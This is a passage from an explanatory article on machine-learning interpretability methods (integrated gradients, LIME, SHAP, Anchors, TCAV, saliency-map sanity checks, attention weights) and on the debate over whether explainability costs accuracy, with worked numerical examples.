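The original paper also claimed that integrated gradients were uniquely justified among methods of their kind. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the paper's uniqueness claims. It gives four sets of axioms that do single out the method within a class of attribution methods.

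The result also depends on the baseline. For photographs this is usually a black image, so black pixels always get a score of zero. Wang and colleagues point out that the method therefore fails to highlight the body of a black object. In a table of data, zero is often informative. For example, a customer with zero missed payments differs from one whose payment history is unknown. A later method, expected gradients, averages the results over many baselines, but someone still has to choose where the baselines come from.

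### Fitting a simple model around one prediction

Gradient methods need access to the network's weights, and they don't work on models without useful gradients, such as collections of decision trees. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, only needs to run the model. This is the surrogate method that DARPA cited in its call. It works in four steps:

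1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies of the input with random parts switched off, by deleting words or turning patches grey.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from which parts were on, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.

The last step looks for the linear model g that minimises

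Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).

Here z is an altered copy, z′ is the list of ones and zeros that records which parts are on, D is the distance between the copy and the original x, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. LIME also limits the number of parts that g can use, to keep the explanation short.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a program that sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The program correctly sorted 94% of the messages held back from training. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The program would probably have done much worse on messages from elsewhere.

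With only two inputs, LIME has four copies to work with. The example function is 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. If all four copies have equal weight, the best linear fit is

g = −1/4 + z₁/2 + z₂/2.

Both slopes are 1/2, but at (1, 1) the surrogate predicts 0.75 instead of f's value of 1. It is off by a quarter at all four points, because a linear model cannot represent an effect that occurs only when both inputs are present. If the weight of a copy instead halves with each input switched off, the slopes rise to 2/3 and the prediction at (1, 1) rises to 8/9, so the choice of weighting changes the explanation even though f stays the same.

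LIME's inventors acknowledged two other limits. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", switching image patches on and off cannot reveal the reason. If the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They thought the method was fairly robust to randomness in its sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that fitting the surrogate introduces uncertainty that users should not overlook.

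### Sharing the credit over every order

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods explain a prediction as a starting value plus one contribution per input. They proposed SHAP, a method that sets the contributions by a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a joint gain among players.

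The rule adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each raises the prediction when it joins:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

M is the number of inputs, S runs over every set of inputs that excludes i, and v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

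In the example, the inputs can change from 0 to 1 in only two orders. If x₁ changes first, f stays at 0 until x₂ changes, so x₂ gets credit for the whole increase of 1. In the other order, x₁ gets that credit. Averaging over the two orders gives each input 1/2. Squaring x₂ doesn't affect this result, because the method evaluates f only where each input is 0 or 1, and squaring leaves both numbers unchanged.

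Lundberg and Lee show that, once v is fixed, Shapley values are the only contributions with three properties. The contributions add up to the prediction, and an absent input gets nothing. If the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before to every combination of other inputs, that input's contribution does not fall. LIME's usual weights do not guarantee these properties, as the prediction of 0.75 shows.

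But LIME's procedure does produce Shapley values if each copy with k inputs on has the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)],

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs from M. The weight is infinite when all inputs are on or all are off, so the surrogate has to be exact there. In the example it becomes z₁/2 + z₂/2, which correctly gives 1 at (1, 1). Lundberg and Lee call this version Kernel SHAP. The number of combinations doubles with every input and passes a billion at 30, so programs try only a sample of them.

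Shapley values and integrated gradients can differ more sharply than they do here. One example is the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers. When the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), integrated gradients credit x₁ with the whole change in output, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input, so only x₁ affects the result. Shapley values credit x₁ and x₂ with half the change each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

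### When two features go together

SHAP needs a prediction for cases where some inputs are unknown, but most models require every input. A program therefore has to fill in the missing values, and how it fills them in can change the explanation when features are correlated.

In a hypothetical example, a lender's model outputs 1 for applicants with a high income and 0 for everyone else. The data also include each applicant's tax band, which is high exactly when income is high, but the model doesn't use it. Half of the applicants have high incomes, so the average prediction is 1/2. For a high earner, the explanation has to account for the difference of 1/2 between the model's prediction and the average.

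One option is to replace an unknown income with that of a random applicant from any tax band. If only the tax band is known, the prediction then stays at 1/2, and the Shapley values are 1/2 for income and 0 for tax band. The other option is to draw the income only from applicants in the same tax band. The tax band alone then raises the prediction to 1, and each feature has a Shapley value of 1/4.

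The values of 1/2 and 0 correctly show which feature the model uses. The two values of 1/4 measure how much each fact reveals about the prediction, and would mislead someone who wanted to know whether the lender used tax bands. But the first option runs the model on impossible applicants with a high income and a low tax band. That is harmless here, but a model that used both features could give almost any output for people unlike those in its training data. LIME has the same problem when it turns patches of a photograph grey.

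Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the second option, then simplify the computation by assuming that features are independent, which amounts to using the first. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two options are sure to agree only when the features are independent.

### Rules that hold a prediction in place

The inventors of LIME published Anchors in 2018, a method that outputs a rule instead of a set of weights. Suppose a program labels a film review positive because it contains "not bad". A linear surrogate gives "not" and "bad" separate weights, and a reader might wrongly expect "not" to make other reviews positive. An anchor would be the rule that the program labels a review positive if it contains both words, almost regardless of what else it contains.

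A rule A that is true of the input x counts as an anchor if

P(f(z) = f(x) | A(z)) ≥ τ,

where z is a random variation of the input that satisfies the rule, f now stands for the predicted label, and τ is a threshold such as 0.95. The program starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, running the model on random variations to estimate how often the label stays the same. Among the rules that pass, it prefers the one that applies to the most inputs.

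Suppose a model labels (x₁, x₂) "high" whenever x₁ · x₂² is above 1/2, and the random variations set each input to 0 or 1 with equal chances. Fixing x₁ at 1 preserves the label only half the time, when x₂ is also 1, so the anchor has to include both inputs. Like LIME, the method needs only the ability to run the model, and its threshold depends on how the program makes the variations. Unlike LIME's weights, its rules also show where they apply. However, for an input close to the border between two labels, the rule may need so many conditions that it covers almost no other cases.

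### Why the methods disagree

The table compares the results for x₁ · x₂² at (1, 1).

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | What the numbers describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 2 | How fast f rises when one input increases slightly |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 2 | How much each input would add if those rates held all the way from zero |
| Integrated gradients | 1/3 | 2/3 | How much each input adds as both rise together from the baseline |
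| Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 | How much each input adds when it switches on, averaged over both orders |
| Equally weighted linear fit | 1/2 | 1/2 | The slopes that best fit the four on/off combinations |

All of these numbers are correct for what they measure. A doctor who wants to know whether a slightly higher blood pressure would change a risk score needs the gradient. Someone who has to explain the full difference between a customer's insurance premium and a standard one needs amounts that add up to that difference, which gradient times input does not always provide.

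Disagreements like these are common in practice. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement to choices that users rarely see, including the baseline, the path from it and the meaning of a missing feature. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices.

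Sarpong and Commey also argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct. This goes too far when the user has a definite question. The lender's model doesn't use tax bands, so if an applicant asks whether it does, an explanation that gives the tax band a quarter of the credit is wrong for that purpose. Some disagreements come from errors, such as using too few points along the path or too few samples. Agreement between methods also proves little. Shapley values and the linear fit both give 1/2 and 1/2 because both ignore what happens between 0 and 1.

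### Testing for a concept

A saliency map, like ProtoPNet's matched pairs, doesn't show which property of an image region mattered. If the map highlights a zebra's flank, the stripes, the colour or the outline may have influenced the prediction. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) proposed TCAV, which lets a user choose a concept, such as stripes, and measures how sensitive the predictions for a whole class are to it.

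The user collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. A program runs the network on both sets and records the activity of all the units in one layer. It then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of recordings. The direction v at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side, stands for the concept. For a photograph x, the sensitivity of the zebra score h to stripes is

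S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v,

where a(x) is the layer's activity for x and ∇h is the gradient of the score with respect to that activity. If the layer had only two units, with a gradient of (1, 2) as in the example function, and the concept's direction were (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity would be 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which the sensitivity is positive.

The method needs access to the network's internals but no retraining. But any collection of pictures, even unrelated ones, will produce some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore typically repeat the procedure 500 times with different random photographs, and accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This test removed a spurious result in which dots seemed important for recognising zebras.

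In two widely used image networks, TCAV confirmed that stripes were relevant to the label "zebra" and red to "fire engine". It also found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron". In a network that graded diabetic eye disease, one sign of more advanced disease had a fairly high TCAV score for the mild grade, which is consistent with the network's tendency to grade mild cases as moderate.

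Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV in a setting where they could check its answers independently. They trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, and varied how often the captions were right. Accuracy on photographs without captions showed how much each network relied on the picture. TCAV scores closely matched these results for cabs and cucumbers, the two labels they reported. Fifty crowd workers using saliency maps, including integrated gradients, identified the more important concept 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

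A concept's direction reflects whatever its example pictures share. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", pinstripes came first, presumably because many of the CEOs wore suits. A user who means to test for an occupation may therefore be testing for clothes. The score also doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a concept that only slightly raises the model's zebra output for every zebra picture still gets the maximum score of 1.

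### Use in 2025 and 2026

Post-hoc methods remain in wide use. Selbæk and Hammer call them "routine companions to black-box models" in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), and Sarpong and Commey consider feature attribution one of the main ways people deal with complex models. These are researchers' impressions, not counts of users.

Researchers still have no agreed way to choose among the methods. Selbæk and Hammer tested explanations on 13 real datasets and 9 artificial ones by adding up each explanation's feature effects and measuring how closely the total matched the model's predictions on new data. When features were independent, SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence plots, an older method that shows the average prediction as one feature varies. On real data with dependent features, SHAP did best. Selbæk and Hammer also deliberately damaged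 some explanations and found that two common quality measures, based on simplicity and sparseness, gave the damaged versions better scores.

TCAV's central idea, that a concept corresponds to a direction in a layer's activity, has become important in research on language models. Researchers can find such a direction much as TCAV does, by comparing the model's activity on texts with and without a property. They can also use a program to find thousands of directions without giving it a list of concepts. The features that Anthropic's researchers traced as Claude 3.5 Haiku added numbers, such as "a number ending in 6", were found this way.

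Researchers using this approach don't have to guess in advance which concepts matter, but they still have to work out what each direction means, as with the learned concepts of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. They can also strengthen or suppress a direction while the model runs and observe whether the output changes. This tests influence more directly than TCAV's sensitivity, which measures only the effect of very small changes, but a direction that affects the output can still be mislabeled.

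## Tests of whether heat maps depend on the model

Nobody knows the correct heat map for a real network's decision, so researchers test explanation methods indirectly, by making a change whose effect on the map is known in advance. An explanation should change if the network loses everything it has learned, and should stay the same if a change leaves the network's behaviour exactly as it was. Several studies from 2017 to 2019 ran such tests, and some popular methods did badly.

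### Erasing what the network has learned

Adebayo and colleagues took Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and replaced its learned weights with random numbers. They began with the layer nearest the output and worked down in 17 steps until no learned weights were left. After each step they made a new heat map for the same photograph and compared it with the original map. They did the same with smaller networks that recognized MNIST's handwritten digits or Fashion MNIST's pictures of clothes. Randomizing each layer on its own gave similar results.

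One measure was the correlation between the two maps' pixels when ranked by score, calculated once with the plus and minus signs and once without. Another, structural similarity, compares patterns of light and dark in small windows of the two maps. Every measure was within 0.002 of zero when a gradient map was compared with pure noise, so high values mean that two maps are alike.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights became random, but maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to get finer detail. Adebayo and colleagues also tried guided backpropagation on a network that estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones. The maps from the trained network and from one with entirely random weights were virtually indistinguishable, so a doctor could not use such a map to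 find out what the network had learned.

Grad-CAM's result is less clear than the gradient's. Its maps for Inception kept about as much structural similarity to the originals as guided backpropagation's maps did.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. Their maps still showed the shape of a bird after several blocks of the network had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But when the ranking included signs, its correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, so whether a pixel counted for or against the label had become arbitrary.

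This happens because both methods multiply by the input, or by its difference from a baseline. Take four pixels with values 0, 0, 1 and 1, and suppose the trained network's gradient is (0.3, −0.2, 0.5, −0.4). Gradient times input gives (0, 0, 0.5, −0.4). If random weights change the gradient to (−0.6, 0.1, −0.3, 0.7), the result is (0, 0, −0.3, 0.7). Both signs flip, but a heat map that shows only the size of each score still marks the same two pixels. The effect is strongest for images such as MNIST digits, where most of the background is zero.

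In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the MNIST and Fashion MNIST images and trained networks until the networks gave the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images. The networks could do this only by memorising, and on new images they did no better than guessing. If an explanation looks the same for such a network as for a properly trained one, it cannot be showing how the images relate to their correct labels. For example, an explanation that stayed the same when CT scans were given random diagnoses would not explain anything about the connection between a scan and the right diagnosis.

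Gradient maps changed substantially in this test, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation maps also changed, but they still showed positive scores for most of the digit. In the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, many signs changed but the digit stayed clearly visible. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could easily mistake these maps for legitimate explanations.

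### The resemblance to an edge detector

An edge detector is a standard image-processing program that marks sharp changes in brightness. It involves no network and no training, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked strikingly like some saliency maps. The closest matches came from guided backpropagation and its variants, whose maps also hardly changed when the network's weights were randomized.

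Adebayo and colleagues used a simple network to show how edges can appear in a map without any learning. The network slides one filter of 3 by 3 weights across the image, replaces negative results with zero, and adds up the results. The gradient for a pixel is the sum of the weights applied to it at the filter positions where the result was positive. In an evenly coloured area, the same positions around every pixel give positive results, so the gradient is the same throughout. At an edge, different positions give positive results and the gradient changes, so the edge appears in the map even if the filter is random. They suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many such layers.

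Heat maps that trace an object's outline easily mislead people, who expect the evidence for a bird to lie along the bird's outline. The crowd workers who rated explanations in earlier studies would probably have liked an edge detector's output, which is highly plausible even though it cannot be faithful to any network.

### Whether the choice of images decides the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the tests had used unsuitable images. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a map can mark little else, whether or not the network is trained. They argued that ImageNet photographs often have the same problem, because a single object sits in the centre. Maps from trained and untrained networks may therefore look alike because of the images rather than the method.

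In their analysis, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers use to compare the maps. They therefore average over tasks:

Λ(x) = Σₜ Pr(t | x) · [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)],

where S(x; Mₜ) is the map of image x for a network trained on task t, S(x; M′) is the map for a random network, and Pr(t | x) is the probability of the task given the image. A method depends on the model if Λ(x) is not zero.

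Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks in which they knew which part of the image held the evidence. In one, each image contained a digit and either a rectangle, an empty circle or no other shape. They trained one network to classify the digit and another to identify the other shape, if any, and both were 99% accurate. In another task, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. A network trained on this task was about 77% accurate.

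Guided backpropagation and the gradient both marked the relevant object in these examples, and their maps looked different for random networks. An edge detector would have marked the baboon as clearly as the espresso, so guided backpropagation does more than detect edges. But Yona and Greenfeld tested only these two methods, and they showed example maps rather than measurements over many images. Their result also doesn't make guided backpropagation useful for the X-ray network, where its map was the same whether or not the network had learned anything.

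Their more important conclusion is that passing such a test proves little. A method passes the revised version if its maps differ on some tasks, even if they are identical on others. A difference also doesn't show that the map is right. A program could use the network's weights to seed a random number generator and display the resulting noise, which would change whenever the weights did but explain nothing. The gradient passed both of the original tests, although it assigns no importance to an input whose effect has levelled off.

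The result also depends on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) randomized the weights of three networks that find and name objects in photographs. They scored how strongly the maps responded from visual signs such as a change of texture. On Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation scored 1 and integrated gradients scored 5, but on EfficientDet-D0 both scored 7. EfficientDet-D0 does not use ReLU, and without ReLU guided backpropagation works like the plain gradient. The scores were subjective and based on 15 images.

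Padmanabhan and colleagues also found a fault in the automatic measure, structural similarity. With random weights, the maps for Faster R-CNN contained a checkerboard pattern, and because of it the maps from guided backpropagation scored as fairly similar to the originals.

### Shifting the input

Other tests make a change that should have no effect. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) changed the scale used for a network's input and adjusted the network to compensate, much as one might convert a model from degrees Celsius to kelvins.

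The function f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₂ equals 3 at (1, 1). If x₁ is recorded on a scale that reads 10 higher, the same case becomes (11, 1), and subtracting 20 from the function keeps the output at 2 × 11 + 1 − 20 = 3. The two functions agree in every other case too, and both have the gradient (2, 1). But gradient times input gives (2, 1) for the first and (22, 1) for the second, so x₁ seems twice as important as x₂ in the first and 22 times as important in the second.

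Integrated gradients gives the same two answers if the baseline is zero in both cases. If the baseline moves with the data, from (0, 0) to (10, 0), the method gives (2, 1) both times.

Kindermans and colleagues found this pattern in a real network. Their first network received MNIST images with black as 0 and white as 1, and the second received them with black as −1 and white as 0. For a unit with weights w and constant b, changing the constant to b − w·m cancels a shift of m in the input. The two networks had the same weights and the same accuracy, 98.3%. Gradient and guided backpropagation maps were identical for both. Gradient times input gave different maps, as did integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. With a black image as the baseline, integrated gradients gave the same map for both networks.

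One can defend integrated gradients here, because zero represents black in the first network's inputs and white in the second's. One map therefore explains the prediction relative to a black image, and the other relative to a white one. That defence works only if the user knows how the software encodes an image. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data first, which removes this kind of shift but not every possible one. They also added a checkerboard to all the images and adjusted the network again. The checkerboard then appeared in the integrated gradients maps even with a black baseline, although no prediction had changed.

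A faithful map should change when the weights become random and stay the same after the shift. The table combines the two studies' results for a uniform shift.

| Method | Weights replaced with random ones | Input shifted and network adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map stays the same |
| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Map stays the same |
| Gradient times input | Image still visible, signs unrelated | Map changes |
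| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Image still visible, signs unrelated | Map changes |

Only the gradient behaves correctly in both columns. Guided backpropagation's success in the second column means little, because an edge detector's output would also stay the same if every pixel were darkened equally.

### Small changes to a photograph

The shift test changes the network and the input together. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, left the network alone and changed only the photograph, by too little for a person to notice. They looked for the noise δ that

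maximises D(I(x), I(x + δ)), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε and the same predicted label,

where I is the map, D measures how different two maps are, and ε limits the change to any pixel value. A program takes up to 300 small steps, each in the direction that alters the map most, and keeps the most different map for which the label is still the same. The slope of a ReLU network is constant except at sudden jumps, which gives the program no direction to follow. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore used a smoothed copy of the network to find the noise and then tried it on the original.

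They tested 512 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. With ε at 8, they could move the brightest part of a map far from the object. In a photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the brightest part to a cloud above the truck, and the network still gave the right label. Integrated gradients was the hardest of their three main methods to attack.

Even random noise of the same size changed the heat maps. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels were still among the top 1,000 afterwards, though the overall shape of the map changed little. It is therefore safer to use a map to find the general area than to rely on particular pixels.

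Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, applied the stability measure from their work on self-explaining networks to existing methods. The measure is the largest value, among inputs x′ close to the input x, of

‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

where e is the explanation. In one case, a network called a dog a bull mastiff with a probability of 0.7308. After an almost invisible change to the photograph the probability was 0.7307, but the gradient map was remarkably different. LIME did especially badly on MNIST digits, and methods that only run the model were in general less stable than those that use gradients.

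These results may reflect the networks more than the methods. For example, a model that outputs the larger of two numbers has a gradient of (1, 0) at (1, 0.99), where only the first number affects the output, and (0, 1) at (0.99, 1), where only the second does. The inputs are nearly the same and the output is 1 both times, but the explanation reverses. Both explanations are correct, and one that stayed the same would have hidden the change in which number affects the output.

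Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at each of the two photographs, and that the maps differ because the network is fragile. The practical danger remains. In one of their examples, a doctor uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy. A tampered image could lead the doctor to the wrong place, and the doctor would have no warning, because the diagnosis would be unchanged.

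Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that the right amount of stability depends on what the explanation is for. They imagine a classifier that relies partly on the object and partly on background noise, where the noise matters only for some images. A developer looking for faults wants the explanation to show the noise. Someone who wants to learn about the objects needs an explanation that leaves the noise out, and such an explanation may have to be more stable than the model.

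Some instability comes from the explanation method rather than the model. LIME draws a new random set of altered copies of the input each time it runs. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) points out that it can therefore give two different explanations for the same prediction by the same model.

For SHAP, a theorem in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) separates the two causes. If a model's output changes at most L times as fast as its input, its exact Shapley values change at most 2L√d times as fast as the input, where d is the number of features and distances are measured in a straight line. So if exact Shapley values change faster than this limit, the model must be changing faster than L. The model that outputs the larger number has an L of 1. With a baseline of zero, its Shapley values go from (0.505, 0.495) to (0.495,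 0.505) between the two inputs above, while the gradient reverses completely. The limit is loose, at 20L for 100 features, and practical programs estimate Shapley values from samples, which adds further instability.

### Checking the marked pixels against the prediction

Another test is to remove the parts of an image that a heat map marks and see whether the prediction gets worse. Wang and colleagues explain that the result is hard to interpret, because the prediction may get worse either because the removed pixels mattered or because the removal left a strange image. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite a study by Tomsett and colleagues that ran sanity checks on the measures of faithfulness and found them unreliable.

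Researchers still use such measures because they lack a better standard. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) describes a method that lets existing image networks produce their own maps in a single pass. It reports separately how well the maps match the kind of map the user asked for and whether the marked patches matter to the network's own predictions, which is the test of faithfulness. Across ten image collections and four measures, the maps did at least as well as a Kernel SHAP reference in 36 of 40 comparisons, and better than random maps in all 40. The reference was an estimate from a limited sample, so a map that matches it is not necessarily close to perfect. The evaluation also used only images that the network classified correctly.

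### Different attention, same prediction

Attention seemed to avoid these problems because the weights are part of the computation. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether they really explain predictions in networks that read text. A recurrent network reads the words in both directions and produces a list of numbers hₜ for each word. The attention weights αₜ combine these lists into one,

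h = Σₜ αₜhₜ,

and the last layer makes its prediction from h.

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, different weights should lead to a different prediction. For each text, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but kept the output almost the same. In one negative film review, the word "waste" had a high weight, and the network gave the review a score of 0.01, where 1 is positive. The score was still 0.01 with new weights that emphasised "was" instead. Shuffling the original weights among the words changed the score by a median of 0.006.

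They also compared the weights with the gradient using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation equal to the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.37 for film reviews but was only about 0.1 for messages about hockey or baseball. Removing one word at a time and measuring the change in the output gave similar results. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, however, the correlation with the gradient was about 0.65 for both kinds of text.

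That difference suggests why the weights can be misleading. In a recurrent network, the numbers stored for "was" also contain information about the words around it. In the extreme case, every word's list holds the same summary of the review, and h equals that summary whatever the weights are, because they sum to one. The attention map would then highlight certain words even though putting the weight on other words would give the same h. The same caution applies to PJ-X's answering map.

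In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but rejected their argument from alternative weights. The component that computes a network's attention weights is trained together with all the others. Jain and Wallace had overwritten its output separately for each text, without showing that any network would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation doesn't have to be the only possible one. Even if two sets of weights lead to the same prediction, which one the network used is still a fact about the network.

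This defence is correct that the original weights describe something the network did. But it doesn't justify a user's concluding from the map that "waste" made the review negative, because the network would have given the same score with its attention on other words.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the networks needed attention. When they gave every word the same attention weight, the F1 score for sorting news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, while the score for finding diabetes in hospital records fell from 0.775 to 0.706. F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. If a network does equally well without learned attention, it is unsurprising that changing the attention weights makes no difference, so they dropped the news tasks from the debate. They also trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting weights. On the diabetes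 task, attention varied a good deal among these networks for patients without the diagnosis, so very different attention weights are less remarkable there than they seem.

Wiegreffe and Pinter ran a fairer version of Jain and Wallace's experiment, training a complete second network to make the same predictions as the first while attending to different words. This worked, but the attention differed less than when Jain and Wallace set the weights by hand. To test whether the weights were useful, Wiegreffe and Pinter then imposed them on a simple network that reads each word in isolation. The table gives the simple network's F1 scores.

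| Weights imposed on the simple network | Diabetes | Type of anaemia | Short film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

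The original weights helped most on three tasks and practically tied on the fourth, so they clearly aren't arbitrary. On the anaemia records, however, the alternative weights were just as useful, and there the test gives no reason to prefer the original explanation. The test also measures only whether the weights pick out words that are informative about the task, and a word can be informative even if the original network didn't rely on it.

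*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objects that the second network had to copy the first one's predictions, including its mistakes. This pushes it towards the same patterns in the data and so towards similar attention, which may be why the alternatives were less extreme. However, *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied the same training to question answering and natural language inference but could not produce different attention. The case against attention is therefore strongest for simple classification.

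### Attention in language models

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that most of these studies tested text classifiers, which differ from current language models. A language model has many attention heads in every layer, each with its own weights, so there is no single map to show the user.

Researchers can switch off an attention head and measure how much worse the model performs. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reports that Michel and colleagues found in 2019 that the heads with the highest average weights were not necessarily the most important. High weights on a heat map may therefore come from a head that matters less than heads with lower weights.

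*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives a case where attention weights did not show whether a language model would follow an instruction. The researchers told the model not to use a certain word, and it sometimes used the word anyway. Where the word was hardest to suppress, average attention to its mention in the instruction was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. The weights show how much information the model takes from each word, but the difference between success and failure must have come from what the model did with that information.

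## Whether explainability costs accuracy

The doubts about heat maps and attention weights would matter much less if a model that people can read predicted as well as a black box. DARPA assumed that readable models usually predicted less well. Gunning and Aha describe an "inherent tension" between performance and explainability and illustrate it with a graph of learning performance against explainability. Deep learning is the most accurate and least explainable method on the graph, and decision trees are the reverse. Methods such as random forests, which combine many decision trees, lie in between. DARPA wanted its teams to develop new techniques in this middle range, so that a developer who needed more of one quality would give up less of the other.

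### A graph without data

Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, soon criticized the graph in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She calls the trade-off a myth and points out that the graph is not based on data. Neither axis has units, and it is unclear which algorithms one would run to reproduce it. Comparing a 1984 decision-tree program with a 2018 deep network, for example, would not be a fair test of readable models.

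Gunning and Aha themselves call the graph "notional" and say only that the most accurate methods are "often" the least explainable. But the missing units remain a problem. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) notes that interpretability is hard to define and even harder to quantify, and Rudin doubts that a single definition is possible, because a restriction that is useful in one field may be useless in another.

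Her other objection is that the graph seems to compare models on a fixed dataset. In practice, analysts train a model, study it, find problems in the data, fix them and train again. A readable model makes this easier, so readability can increase accuracy.

Rudin had seen this in a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text trouble tickets, accounting records for cables going back to the 1890s, and reports from a new manhole inspection programme. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team improved performance much more by interpreting the results and reprocessing the data, which exposed errors and false assumptions about where the data came from. The most accurate models they found used only a few meaningful inputs.

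This is a single project, described by someone who worked on it, and no other team tried the same work with a black box. Another team might have found some of the same errors with post-hoc methods, as LIME revealed that a newsgroup classifier was relying on the word "Posting". Still, the case shows that a contest on fixed data can miss much of what determines accuracy in practice.

Rudin's claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, usually tables whose columns a person understands, such as age or number of missed payments. She writes that on well-prepared data of this kind, deep networks and large collections of decision trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. In her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, she had not yet encountered a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box.

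### Three rules and a secret score

A fair comparison needs the best readable model. Older programs build a decision tree one condition at a time, choosing whichever condition helps most at that point, and then remove conditions that turn out not to help. According to Rudin, they might use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy. When such a tree predicts badly, nobody can tell whether trees are too simple for the problem or the program missed a better tree.

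CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) removes this doubt for one kind of model, a list of if-then rules that a person reads from the top until one applies. It looks for the list f that minimises

(1/n) · Σᵢ [f is wrong about training example i] + λ · (number of rules in f).

The bracket is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so the first term is the fraction of the n training examples that are predicted wrongly. The constant λ is the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

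Suppose a list of three rules misclassifies 34% of the examples. With a penalty of 0.01 per rule, its total is 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. A fourth rule that cuts the error to 33.5% raises the total to 0.375, so CORELS would reject it. A fourth rule that cuts the error to 32% lowers the total to 0.36, so CORELS would choose the longer list.

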